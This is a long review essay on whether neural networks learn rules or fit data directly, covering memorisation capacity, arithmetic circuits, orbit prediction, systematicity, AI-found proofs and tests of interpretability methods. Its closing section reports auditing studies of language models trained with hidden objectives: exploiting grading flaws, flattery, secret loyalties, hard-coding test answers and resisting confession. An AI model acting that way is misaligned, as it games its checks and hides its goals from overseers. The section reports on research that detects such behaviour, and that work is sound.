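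The algebra is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. In an ordinary kernel machine the a's are fixed after training, whereas in Domingos's formula they depend on the new case, as he acknowledged. His similarity measure also depends on the whole course of training, so a researcher has to train the network to find out what it treats as similar. Above all, the formula applies to any network trained this way, including one that has learned a rule. The model with 20 weights can be described as comparing each new case with two old ones or as multiplying A by 0.96 and nearly ignoring B, and both descriptions are of the same function. The modular addition network can likewise be described in terms of past examples, even though it adds by rotation.

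The claim is stronger for networks with extremely wide layers. Ariosto (2024) explains in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* that a network approaches a Gaussian process, a method closely related to kernel machines, as the number of units per layer grows without limit and the training set stays the same size. In this limit, the network's measure of similarity is fixed in advance. But Ariosto notes that layer width and training set size are usually comparable in practice, so the limit does not describe working networks well. Wilson considers learning the measure of similarity to be what most distinguishes neural networks from older methods. If he is right, saying that a network compares new cases with old ones leaves out how it learns to measure their similarity, which is the part of the explanation that people most want.

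### Can a language model store its training data?

Exact fit, double descent and benign overfitting all concern models that can reproduce their whole training set, which many language models cannot do. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. The ratio is lower for very large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 15 per parameter.

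To judge whether that is too much to memorise, one needs to know how much a parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with random data, where there is nothing to learn except the data themselves. They trained small models of the GPT type, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. The amount memorised is

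bits in the data − bits needed to write out the data with the model's help.

As the training set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

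The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter using random labels and a different family of transformers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead estimated the smallest dimension at which a transformer memorises a data set perfectly, and found that it grew only with the logarithm of the data set's size.

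Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama model could hold only 28.8 billion bits. If each training token contained just one bit that the model could not work out from general patterns, the data would exceed the model's capacity by a factor of about 520. The same calculation gives a factor of about four for Kimi K2, so neither model is over-parameterised, although nobody has measured the capacity of a model as large as Kimi K2 in this way.

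Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. The models memorised small training sets. They began to predict new text better only once the training set exceeded their capacity, and double descent appeared at the same point. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store passages separately has to use what they have in common. This cannot be the only way networks generalise, because the image networks in the random-label experiment could have memorised all their labels and generalised anyway. With large training sets, the models could still complete some of the passages they had trained on, but no more often than passages they had never seen. These results are averages over text without duplicates, so a model could still store a famous poem word for word.

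Language models therefore match only part of the direct-fit account. They depend on dense and wide sampling, as Hasson and colleagues require, and do not need an exact fit. But a model with so little memory per token cannot work mainly by looking up similar passages. It has to store something that many passages share, and a measurement in bits cannot show whether it stores this as rules.

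## Do networks learn rules or collections of shortcuts?

A language model could store a few general procedures in place of its training text, or a huge number of narrow regularities that each help with some inputs. A network that has learned a rule should succeed on new combinations of familiar parts, using the same mechanism for all of them. One that fits its data directly should succeed only near the cases it has seen, and researchers who look inside should find many local mechanisms. Nastase and colleagues expect the second result for language. They think models rely on a dense map of past usage and never discover "portable symbolic axioms".

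Each side thus makes one prediction about behaviour and another about mechanism, and a network may match only one of them. Test scores alone cannot show whether a network has learned a rule, because enough shortcuts together can give the right answer to a problem that was not in its training data, and a network that has a rule can still fail if something else in it interferes.

### Arithmetic from many small patterns

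Arithmetic is a good test case because it has a short, well-known procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, none specially trained on arithmetic.

To find the parts that matter, the researchers recorded a model's activity on one problem, such as 21 + 17, then gave it another, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activity with the recording. If the output moved away from 158 and towards 38, that component mattered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where units in the second half of the network produced the answer. This circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance and needed only about 200 units, or 1.5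 per cent, in each of the later layers.

Each of these units responds to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another type responds when the first number is even. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158 fits the third.

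Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They sorted 91 per cent of the most important units into heuristic types, then disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the disabled type, and by less on other problems. The model was also much more likely to get a problem wrong when they disabled units from all the types relevant to it than when they disabled the same number of unrelated units.

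The model's mistakes also look unlike those of someone following a procedure. The problems it got wrong had more relevant units on average than those it got right, but those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems that too few units covered. In Pythia, whose developers saved copies during training, the heuristics built up gradually and were the main mechanism from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. The researchers saw no sign of the change that occurred in the small network that learned modular addition, where a general procedure replaced an earlier method.

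This is strong evidence for many local mechanisms, but the way the models read numbers was an unusual handicap. Llama 3 reads 226 as one symbol, so it cannot line up digits in columns unless it first works out the digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model which reads one digit at a time might work differently. They also chose the types of pattern themselves, so they may have missed patterns that are harder to name.

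### Addition on a helix

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) studied almost the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they report that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers on a kind of helix. Part of this representation grows steadily with the number, and the rest traces circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the answer, much as the modular addition network adds angles.

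To add 23 and 45, for example, a model can use the circle that repeats every 10, where 23 is at 108 degrees and 45 is at 180. The angles add up to 288 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 8. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 82.8 and 162 degrees, which add up to 244.8 degrees, the position of 68. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by replacing parts of the models' activity with the fitted helix, and found that the models depended on the helix. But they could not identify the exact steps by which units combine the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

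The heuristics and the helix may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. A unit that favours numbers ending in 8 responds to one place on the helix's period-10 circle, and a unit that favours 150 to 180 responds to one stretch of the number line. The heuristics would then describe what the units do, and the helix would describe how the numbers they work on are encoded. Nikankin and colleagues say that earlier work on wave-like number codes captured only part of a more complicated mechanism. Which account is more fundamental depends on the steps that remain unexplained. The model has a rule for addition if the units jointly carry out one trigonometric operation, but only an orderly way of representing numbers if each unit handles its own set of problems.

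Claude 3.5 Haiku combines both kinds of mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produced 95. The model reused this memorised fact about 6 and 9 in other contexts. The same features were active in quite different texts, including a list of references where the model had to predict the year a journal volume appeared.

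Whether a network reuses its parts matters more than whether it memorised them. The school method for addition, for example, relies on a memorised table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. The table is a collection of local facts, but applying it to every column, from right to left, makes it a rule. A child can then add any two 20-digit numbers, of which there are about 10^40 pairs.

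### Orbits without Newton's law

A network might also predict well using a different rule from the one its makers hoped for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the planets' positions at regular intervals, the network predicted their next positions. On new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

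The planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation,

force ∝ (mass of sun × mass of planet) ÷ distance².

To find out whether the network used anything like it, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. A network that already kept track of the force should need few examples. They supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to match the outputs. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, among them

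force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

force ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁),

where m₁ is one of the two masses and r is the distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses and distances, the same search found Newton's law every time.

One could call the test unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and the network could not have learned it from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two forces from each test system, so that only the distance varied within a system. In the test on our own solar system, they also rescaled the forces, which removed the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor.

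In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary symbol, so neighbouring positions had nothing in common until training linked them. Even after training, the network's map of space was too imprecise for it to measure distances well. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use, and tested how well a weighted sum of its activity matched various quantities. In the table, 1 is a perfect match.

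| Positions the network could see | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees only two positions needs the force, because for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and one step earlier was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, so the planet's next position is (0.980, 0.199). A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton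 explained them.

The two-position result is less surprising than it looks, since a network given only two positions could hardly have predicted well without computing the force. All the suns in this experiment also had the same mass. If their masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls. A match between activity and force shows that the network's activity contains information about the force, but not that the network uses it.

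Liu and colleagues' view of the ellipse-fitting networks as curve fitters that in effect memorise their training data seems too harsh. An ellipse is a compact rule with a few adjustable numbers, and it holds for planets the network has never seen. The networks that used it also predicted better over long stretches than the Newtonian ones. However, Kepler's rule does not give the force. Training a network to predict accurately evidently doesn't lead it to the deepest law behind its data if a shallower one predicts well enough.

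Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves, and the transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When they retrained models to output the board itself, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The models had kept as much information about the board as their task required. Learning to predict moves still helped with another task, judging which colour had more pieces. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 95.6 per cent accurate at this, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that started from scratch.

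Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from mid-2025 a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. The models' predictions for the remaining positions were mostly poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law, so a model that can state a rule may still fail to apply it.

### Documents that show a method

If models answer questions by applying rules, the training documents that matter most should be those that show how to do something. Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training text. For each question, they estimated how much each document in the sample had contributed to the model's answer by approximating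 what would change if the document had carried slightly more or less weight in training.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. A document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same kind that used different numbers. Many of these documents demonstrated a method, for example in a formula or code.

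This is evidence against the idea that models solve such problems by finding a near match and copying its answer, but it does not show what form the method takes inside the model. A model could learn a procedure from many worked examples, or the examples could strengthen hundreds of heuristics that all slope problems share. The sample was also a small part of the training text, so it may have missed influential documents containing the answers.

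### The systematicity objection

The argument that networks cannot really follow rules is older than language models. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the source of the example about John and Mary. They called the ability to understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" systematicity, and argued as follows:

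1. People's abilities to understand related sentences come together, and this is no accident.
2. If the mind builds thoughts from symbols by rules, this is to be expected, because the same symbols and the same rule produce both thoughts.
3. Someone could build a network that handles one sentence and not the other.
4. So the fact that a mind is a network does not explain systematicity. If a network is systematic because it carries out a symbol system, the symbols provide the explanation.

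The third step concerns what a network could be like, not what training usually produces. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested what training produces in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. When they held back commands at random, the networks got more than 99 per cent of them right. But when the training data contained "jump" only by itself, alongside "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, the best network got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. The direct-fit view predicts this, because commands held back at random have close neighbours in the training data, while "jump twice" had none in the sense relevant to how the network generalised.

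Five years later the same researchers got a different result by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Memorising a meaning was therefore useless, and only the skill of combining words carried over from one task to the next. The network then handled new combinations about as systematically as people did, and it passed the "jump" test. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in training.

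Large language models can overcome that limit too. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed a model 14 examples of how to split a command into parts and solve the parts in order. The model then got at least 99 per cent right in every version of Lake and Baroni's original test, including the one with longer outputs, where ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 16 per cent. Its training text may have included similar commands. But today's models write long programs that work only if thousands of familiar parts fit together in new ways, so the claim that networks cannot be systematic is no longer credible.

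Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they had asked for an explanation. Systematicity follows from the design of a symbol system, but in a network it depends on the training, as the two experiments with "jump" confirm. That dependence may be an advantage, since people are not perfectly systematic either. Nastase and colleagues offer an explanation without symbols. They argue that a word in a context new to the model still has a position in its embedding space, and that the model derives the meaning from what lies around that position. They may be right, but the explanation has to cover the failure of 2018 as well as the later successes. "Jump twice" was equally new to all of these networks, but they had learned different spaces, so it would be useful to know why some training produces a space in which "jump" behaves like "walk".

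### One network for rules and facts

While preparing a talk in 2025, the physicist Lenka Zdeborová asked ChatGPT for research on networks that have to generalise and memorise at once. It described a relevant paper by three real researchers, but the paper did not exist. The chatbot had learned what such a reference looks like, but a correct answer required a stored fact. ChatGPT then suggested a simple model of the problem, which Farné and colleagues turned into the Rules-and-Facts model.

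Each input x in this model is a list of d random numbers, and its label is either +1 or −1:

label = sign(w* · x), with probability 1 − ε

label = +1 or −1 at random, with probability ε.

The first line is the rule, which multiplies the input by a hidden list of weights, w*, adds up the results and keeps only the sign. The second line produces the facts, which make up a share ε of the examples and follow no pattern. The training data don't include w* or mark which labels are facts. The learner's generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it gets the rule wrong, and its memorisation error is the share of facts from the training set that it gets wrong.

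A learner with only one weight for each input number cannot do well on both. Even if it found w* exactly, it would be right about only half of the facts. Farné and colleagues therefore analysed kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new case with all the training examples. If ρ is the overlap between two inputs, all that matters about the measure of similarity in this model can be written as

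similarity = aρ + bρ².

The overlap ρ of an input with itself is 1. Two different inputs with 10,000 numbers each typically have an overlap of about 0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The first term lets each example influence predictions for all the others, which is how the learner picks up the rule. The second term hardly affects predictions for any example but its own, so it can store a fact without disturbing the other predictions.

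For a learner that minimises squared error, the best balance is

b ÷ a = π ÷ (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This comes to 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.28 if half of them are. At this balance, a learner with practically no regularisation remembers every fact and also learns the rule as well as any kernel machine trained this way can. With a smaller b, it needs regularisation to learn the rule that well, which makes it forget some facts. With a larger b, it remembers every fact but learns the rule less well. In one case with a tenth of the labels random, the balanced learner was wrong on 20.8 per cent of new inputs, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible method.

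The gap between these learners and the best possible method widens with more data. Quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves these learners' error, but it would cut the best method's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues do not know whether any network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still keep the facts.

They also ran an experiment with CIFAR10 pictures. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars, out of 6,144 training pictures in total. They trained networks without regularisation, froze every layer except the last, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. When the frozen layers were random and untrained, the network with the best penalty strength for new cats and dogs mislabelled many of the cars. A trained two-layer network did better on both the new animals and the cars, but still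 mislabelled some cars. A trained four-layer network labelled every car correctly at the penalty strength that was best for new cats and dogs.

So one network can generalise and memorise without trading one for the other, though Farné and colleagues cannot say how training achieves this or whether depth is the reason. The cars may have made the task easier than in the mathematical model, because they look nothing like the animals and a network could deal with them separately. "Rule" also has a weak meaning here, covering any pattern that carries over to new cases, and telling cats from dogs is Lillicrap and Kording's own example of a skill that nobody can write down. The experiment doesn't show whether the general pattern a network learns is one mechanism or many.

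### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2020 Hasson and colleagues thought that direct-fit models could not invent mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page argument by Claude. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026),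 the argument settled a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the training text could not have contained them. Text that merely resembled a proof would have failed the check, because a single false step was enough to fail it. If direct fit is reliable only close to known cases, then either these systems do more than direct fit or "close" includes theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

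A defender of direct fit can still reasonably reply that the model writes out its reasoning and builds each step on the previous ones. Each step may resemble steps in the training data even though the whole argument resembles nothing there. Similarly, a child can add two 20-digit numbers that no one has added before by looking up one pair of digits at a time. The defender can then keep the idea that each prediction is local, but has to give up the claim that a system built from such predictions must stay near its data.

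We cannot tell from the proofs which kind of mechanism chose the steps. The network had help with the first proof from Alpöge, who says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that he guided the approach until late in the work. A proof checker also makes unreliable guesses useful. Suppose a model's suggestion for the next step is right one time in ten, and the checker rejects the wrong ones. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99 per cent. Either a bag of heuristics or a model with a real grasp of the subject could make a lot of progress under those conditions.

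The finished proof also reveals little about how the model wrote it. It follows the rules of logic perfectly, but the model may not have used those rules to decide what to write. When Lindsey and his co-authors asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, a method that did not appear in their trace of the calculation. To learn how a model finds a proof, researchers would have to trace the internal computation behind its choice of steps, as Nikankin and colleagues did for 226 − 68.

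## Do interpretability methods find the right answer when it is known?

An interpretability method can give a convincing but wrong account of a model's internal computation. Jonas and Kording proposed testing methods on systems that people already understand. Researchers have since done this with neural networks, either by building a network to a chosen design or by hiding something in a trained model and seeing whether anyone finds it.

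### Units that respond to one class

Researchers often single out units that respond to one kind of thing, on the assumption that the network depends on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on three image recognisers. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (A − B) ÷ (A + B),

where A is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and B is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then silenced units one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

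A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much silencing it harmed the network. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a CIFAR10 network it was −0.428, so silencing a more selective unit tended to do less harm, mainly because of a pattern in the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. As more units were silenced, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, presumably because memorising takes up more of a network's capacity.

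Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes, but not for simpler properties such as curves. Silencing one unit at a time also fails to reveal functions that other units can perform too. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews later experiments, which gave mixed results. One group removed many units together and found signs that selectivity helps. Another found that silencing a class-selective unit reduces accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class the unit responds to most, while other classes improve enough to hide the loss in overall accuracy. A third found that units sharply tuned to the angle of an edge matter more than weakly tuned units.

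Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem of backups by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises average selectivity across the network. With a penalty, one network's accuracy on a small version of ImageNet rose by more than 2 per cent. A CIFAR10 network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 per cent when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced every network's accuracy. The penalty also made even the most selective combinations of units they could find less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved from single units to combinations.

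So a network can sort pictures well without units tuned to cats or dogs. A network that has such a unit may still use it, but the unit's tuning alone is not evidence that it does.

### Testing without an answer key

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes that neuroscientists test their tools on trained networks, arguing that these are a better testing ground than a microprocessor. Like brains, trained networks learn their task and consist of many simple parts that work in parallel. Experimenters can also record everything in a network, so they can't blame a failed analysis on unmeasured regions.

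Lindsay thinks that not knowing in advance how a trained network works is an advantage when testing interpretability methods. People who know the answer may let it guide them, and people who design test systems tend to choose mechanisms that are easy to describe. She proposes that researchers use a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then run a new experiment that could prove it wrong. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit passed a test of this kind when it predicted mistakes on long nested lists.

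She also replies to Lillicrap and Kording. There may be no satisfying account of every trained network, but she expects some description to be shorter than a list of all the weights and activity. She thinks that if her programme failed to find one, neuroscientists would have learned something important about their own goals.

One weakness of the proposal is that a failed prediction is ambiguous unless someone knows what is in the network, although a confirmed prediction is good evidence for a method.

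### Networks built to a known design

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a program that turns a short piece of code into the weights of a transformer. One example computes, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are x. For the text "xaxx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Tracr reserves one direction in the network's activity for a number that is 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and sets an attention head to attend equally to every position up to the current one. The head therefore averages this number over those positions, which gives the share of x's. No training takes place, so researchers know what every part is for.

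ACDC, the best-known automatic method for finding circuits, came out the same year. Arthur Conmy and colleagues designed it to remove a network's connections one at a time and restore only those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. It recovered the wiring of small Tracr networks. Other researchers had already worked out by hand how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year, so Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on that too. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 belonged to the circuit those researchers had found.

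Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with most weights at zero and a separate direction for each variable, so a method could succeed on them and fail on a trained network. InterpBench, published by Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is a set of networks intended to be more realistic. Gradient descent trains each one to follow a given program internally. During training, the activity of one part is copied from a run on one input into a run on another, and the network is trained to produce the output the program would give with the corresponding variable swapped. Training also penalises any effect that parts outside the planned circuit have on the output. ACDC was among the more accurate methods on these networks, but accuracy varied from network to network.

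These scores measure whether a method finds the right connections. They don't measure whether anyone can then work out what the connections compute.

### One behaviour, thousands of explanations

A test with a known answer assumes that there is only one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to try nearly every explanation. They distinguish a "where-then-what" strategy, in which a researcher looks for a circuit that does the job by itself and then interprets its units, from a "what-then-where" strategy. In the second, the researcher starts with a candidate procedure and looks for places in the network whose activity behaves like the procedure's steps, even when the researcher swaps activity between inputs.

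Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Starting from circuits, they found 85 that gave every answer correctly on their own. These had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from procedures, they tried only two. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks for "A but not B" or "B but not A". Both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 placements.

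One unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts any activity above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the unit computes "or", while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will conclude that it computes "and". If later units can use either reading, both interpretations remain possible.

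As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. No network had only one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

I would not read these counts as the number of serious rivals that a researcher faces in practice. 

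These counts are so high partly because the tests are lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on its own, even if the full network didn't need it, whereas Gao and colleagues also checked that deleting their circuits ruined performance. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs, so different explanations can easily fit them all. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. The modular addition network had to handle 12,769 inputs, which presumably rules out far more explanations.

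Still, the result shows that an explanation can score perfectly on the usual criteria without being the only one that does. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't reduce the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network, and that finding a single one requires stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every part left out. The result also makes benchmarks harder to interpret, because a method that misses the planted circuit may have found another that works equally well.

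### Readable features in random networks

Another kind of test uses a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the original and randomised models. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it from examples, then use the description to judge which words in other examples activated it.

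In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were about the same, particularly for larger models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the trained model as fresh random noise. This suggests that much of the readability comes from the text. The word "file" enters a random network as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it.

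Some people compared the result to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found activity in a dead salmon. Replies in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly blamed the scoring. A feature that responds to a single word is the easiest to describe, so a random network full of such features scores well. One reply quoted a control that Anthropic had run in 2023 on a one-layer model. The random version of that model also had many single-word features, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

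Heap and colleagues largely agree. They found that features in the random models responded to one or a few words, while those in the trained models responded to more varied words in later layers. They dispute only that a high average score shows that autoencoders capture something real in trained models.

That defence doesn't cover a test in which the right features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activity by adding up about 20 feature directions at a time from a list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features to look for. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. But three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best found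 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were common. When every feature was equally common, the best design found 99.9 per cent, so the task is possible.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which some components stayed at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at editing a model's behaviour. In one version the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves room to learn and slightly weakens the comparison. Even so, the usual scores are clearly not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examines the scores and recommends dropping two from the standard benchmark.

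A better check may be whether the same features recur when an autoencoder is retrained. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that autoencoders on a random GPT-2 can get high readability scores even though their features change with each training run. Autoencoders on trained models can also do poorly on this check. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports one case in which two autoencoders for the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Other methods can pass the random-network control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features directly in models' raw dimensions and found none in two random models and 11 in a third.

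### Finding a hidden objective

The tests closest to practical use are auditing games, in which one team trains a language model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the objective was to exploit flaws in how the model was graded. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

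People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning.

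Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They made 56 models by training on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, then applying one of two kinds of further training to stop the model confessing. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

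| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with the same help | 51.6 |
| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |

The most successful tools got the model to write in formats where its training against confession had less effect, without examining its internal activity. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In one case their features pointed to AI regulation, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but other tools reached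 14 or 15.

Some of these failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have done better with the same evidence.

Newer methods have raised the scores a little. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned, and reached 59 per cent on the same 56 models, compared with 44 per cent for the best method that reads internal activity. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), from November, first screened 13 models from a smaller set in the same benchmark and found that only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. Its own method worked on all seven. An auditor who missed the behaviour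 in one of the other six might have failed because the model did not clearly show it.

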